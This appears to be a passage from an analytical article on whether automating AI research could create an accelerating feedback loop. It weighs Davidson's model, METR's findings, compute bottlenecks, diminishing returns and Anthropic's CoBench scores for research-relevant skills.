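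Suppose ten more points on the capability index triple a company's research labour. If compute is fixed and research effort grows with the square root of labour (an exponent of one half), effort rises to 1.73 times its previous level. But good ideas have become rarer, so the next ten points take 1.5 times as much effort as the last ten. They arrive in 87% of the time the last ten took, and progress accelerates. If the exponent is 0.3, effort rises to only 1.39 times its previous level, the next ten points take 8% longer than the last ten, and progress slows. Progress also slows if the exponent is one half but ten points only double research labour.

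METR's findings changed Davidson's view of the first stage most. Anthropic's index scores rose by about two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and Davidson would have expected so much extra research labour to require a much larger rise. The other two stages also look a little stronger now. The pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, and some of the speedup seems to have come from progress becoming easier to make.

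Someone who doubts that AI caused the speedup may still have to become less sceptical about what automation would do later. If AI added little labour and progress doubled anyway, the same effort must have produced more progress than before, so the third stage is stronger than it looked. That stronger stage would help the loop accelerate once AI does automate research.

In the 12 November version of Davidson's argument, anyone who accepts that progress became faster must make the revision. The 18 November version adds an exception for the case in which hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster, since that growth would explain the extra progress without a change in any stage of the loop. Tadepalli offers an explanation of this kind, arguing that Anthropic expanded its experiment compute.

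A sceptic could also credit the speedup to a new method whose gains are temporary, a possibility Davidson does not discuss. The earlier version gives reinforcement learning as an example of progress becoming easier. If a new method produces large gains for a year or two and then runs out, the third stage is stronger only during that time, and might be back to its old strength by the time AI can do research alone. The sceptic would then have to revise their estimate of past returns to research effort, but not necessarily of future returns.

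### Why the loop may stay weak

The supply of compute is the most serious obstacle for the forecasts. A company can run more copies of an AI researcher within weeks, but each copy needs chips to test its ideas, and chip factories take years to build. In the November 12 version, Davidson wrote that Anthropic's doubling ruled out the strong view that extra labour barely helps when compute growth stays the same. Six days later, he revised this to say that the doubling "counts against" the most extreme form of that view.

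The more moderate version could easily still be true. Davidson finds it plausible that compute will cap the speedup at several times today's pace. If a shortage of experiments kept methods from ever improving more than five times as fast as they used to, and training compute supplied half of baseline progress, overall progress could reach at most three times its old pace. A company that had already doubled its pace would then be halfway to the ceiling, though its progress up to that point would look the same as the start of an explosion.

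Some methods may also work only at a scale that nobody has reached, so even researchers who thought a hundred times as fast could not discover them until someone had enough compute to train at that scale. METR saw no significant bottleneck coming in the next year, which counts a little against this concern, though METR was not confident in that view.

Diminishing returns could hold back the loop even with plenty of compute, because as ideas become harder to find, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the present pace. One possible result is the steady case that Anthropic excluded from its threshold in July, in which AI does more of the research every month but benchmark scores still rise in a straight line. METR's figures show that AI's help has recently grown faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, but they can't establish that this will continue.

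The forecasts also assume that higher scores lead to better research. Mowshowitz's account of the August report describes CoBench, an Anthropic test that is closer to the company's own work. Models have to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff solved in the past, excluding those that Claude Mythos Preview can already diagnose reliably. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff.

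| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 (unreleased) | 62.8% |

Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, which Mowshowitz reckons is about a month of progress, but it did much better than the others on CoBench. An overall index can therefore miss a large improvement in the skills that matter for research, so the sceptics' complaint about benchmarks can also be a reason to think progress is faster than the index suggests.

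But the three scores do not support a confident extrapolation to 85%. Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor, and Anthropic left out the problems Mythos Preview could solve, which lowered that model's score. Finding the cause of a known problem is also easier than deciding which problem is worth a month of a team's time. Anthropic's engineers seem to see the same difference. A substantial number thought AI might fully replace junior staff within several months, by Mowshowitz's account, while the company still regarded its senior researchers as especially hard to replace.

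Even a weak feedback loop would leave AI progress much faster than it used to be. In the 12 November version, Davidson expected that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerated after that, and thought the world was not ready for that pace.
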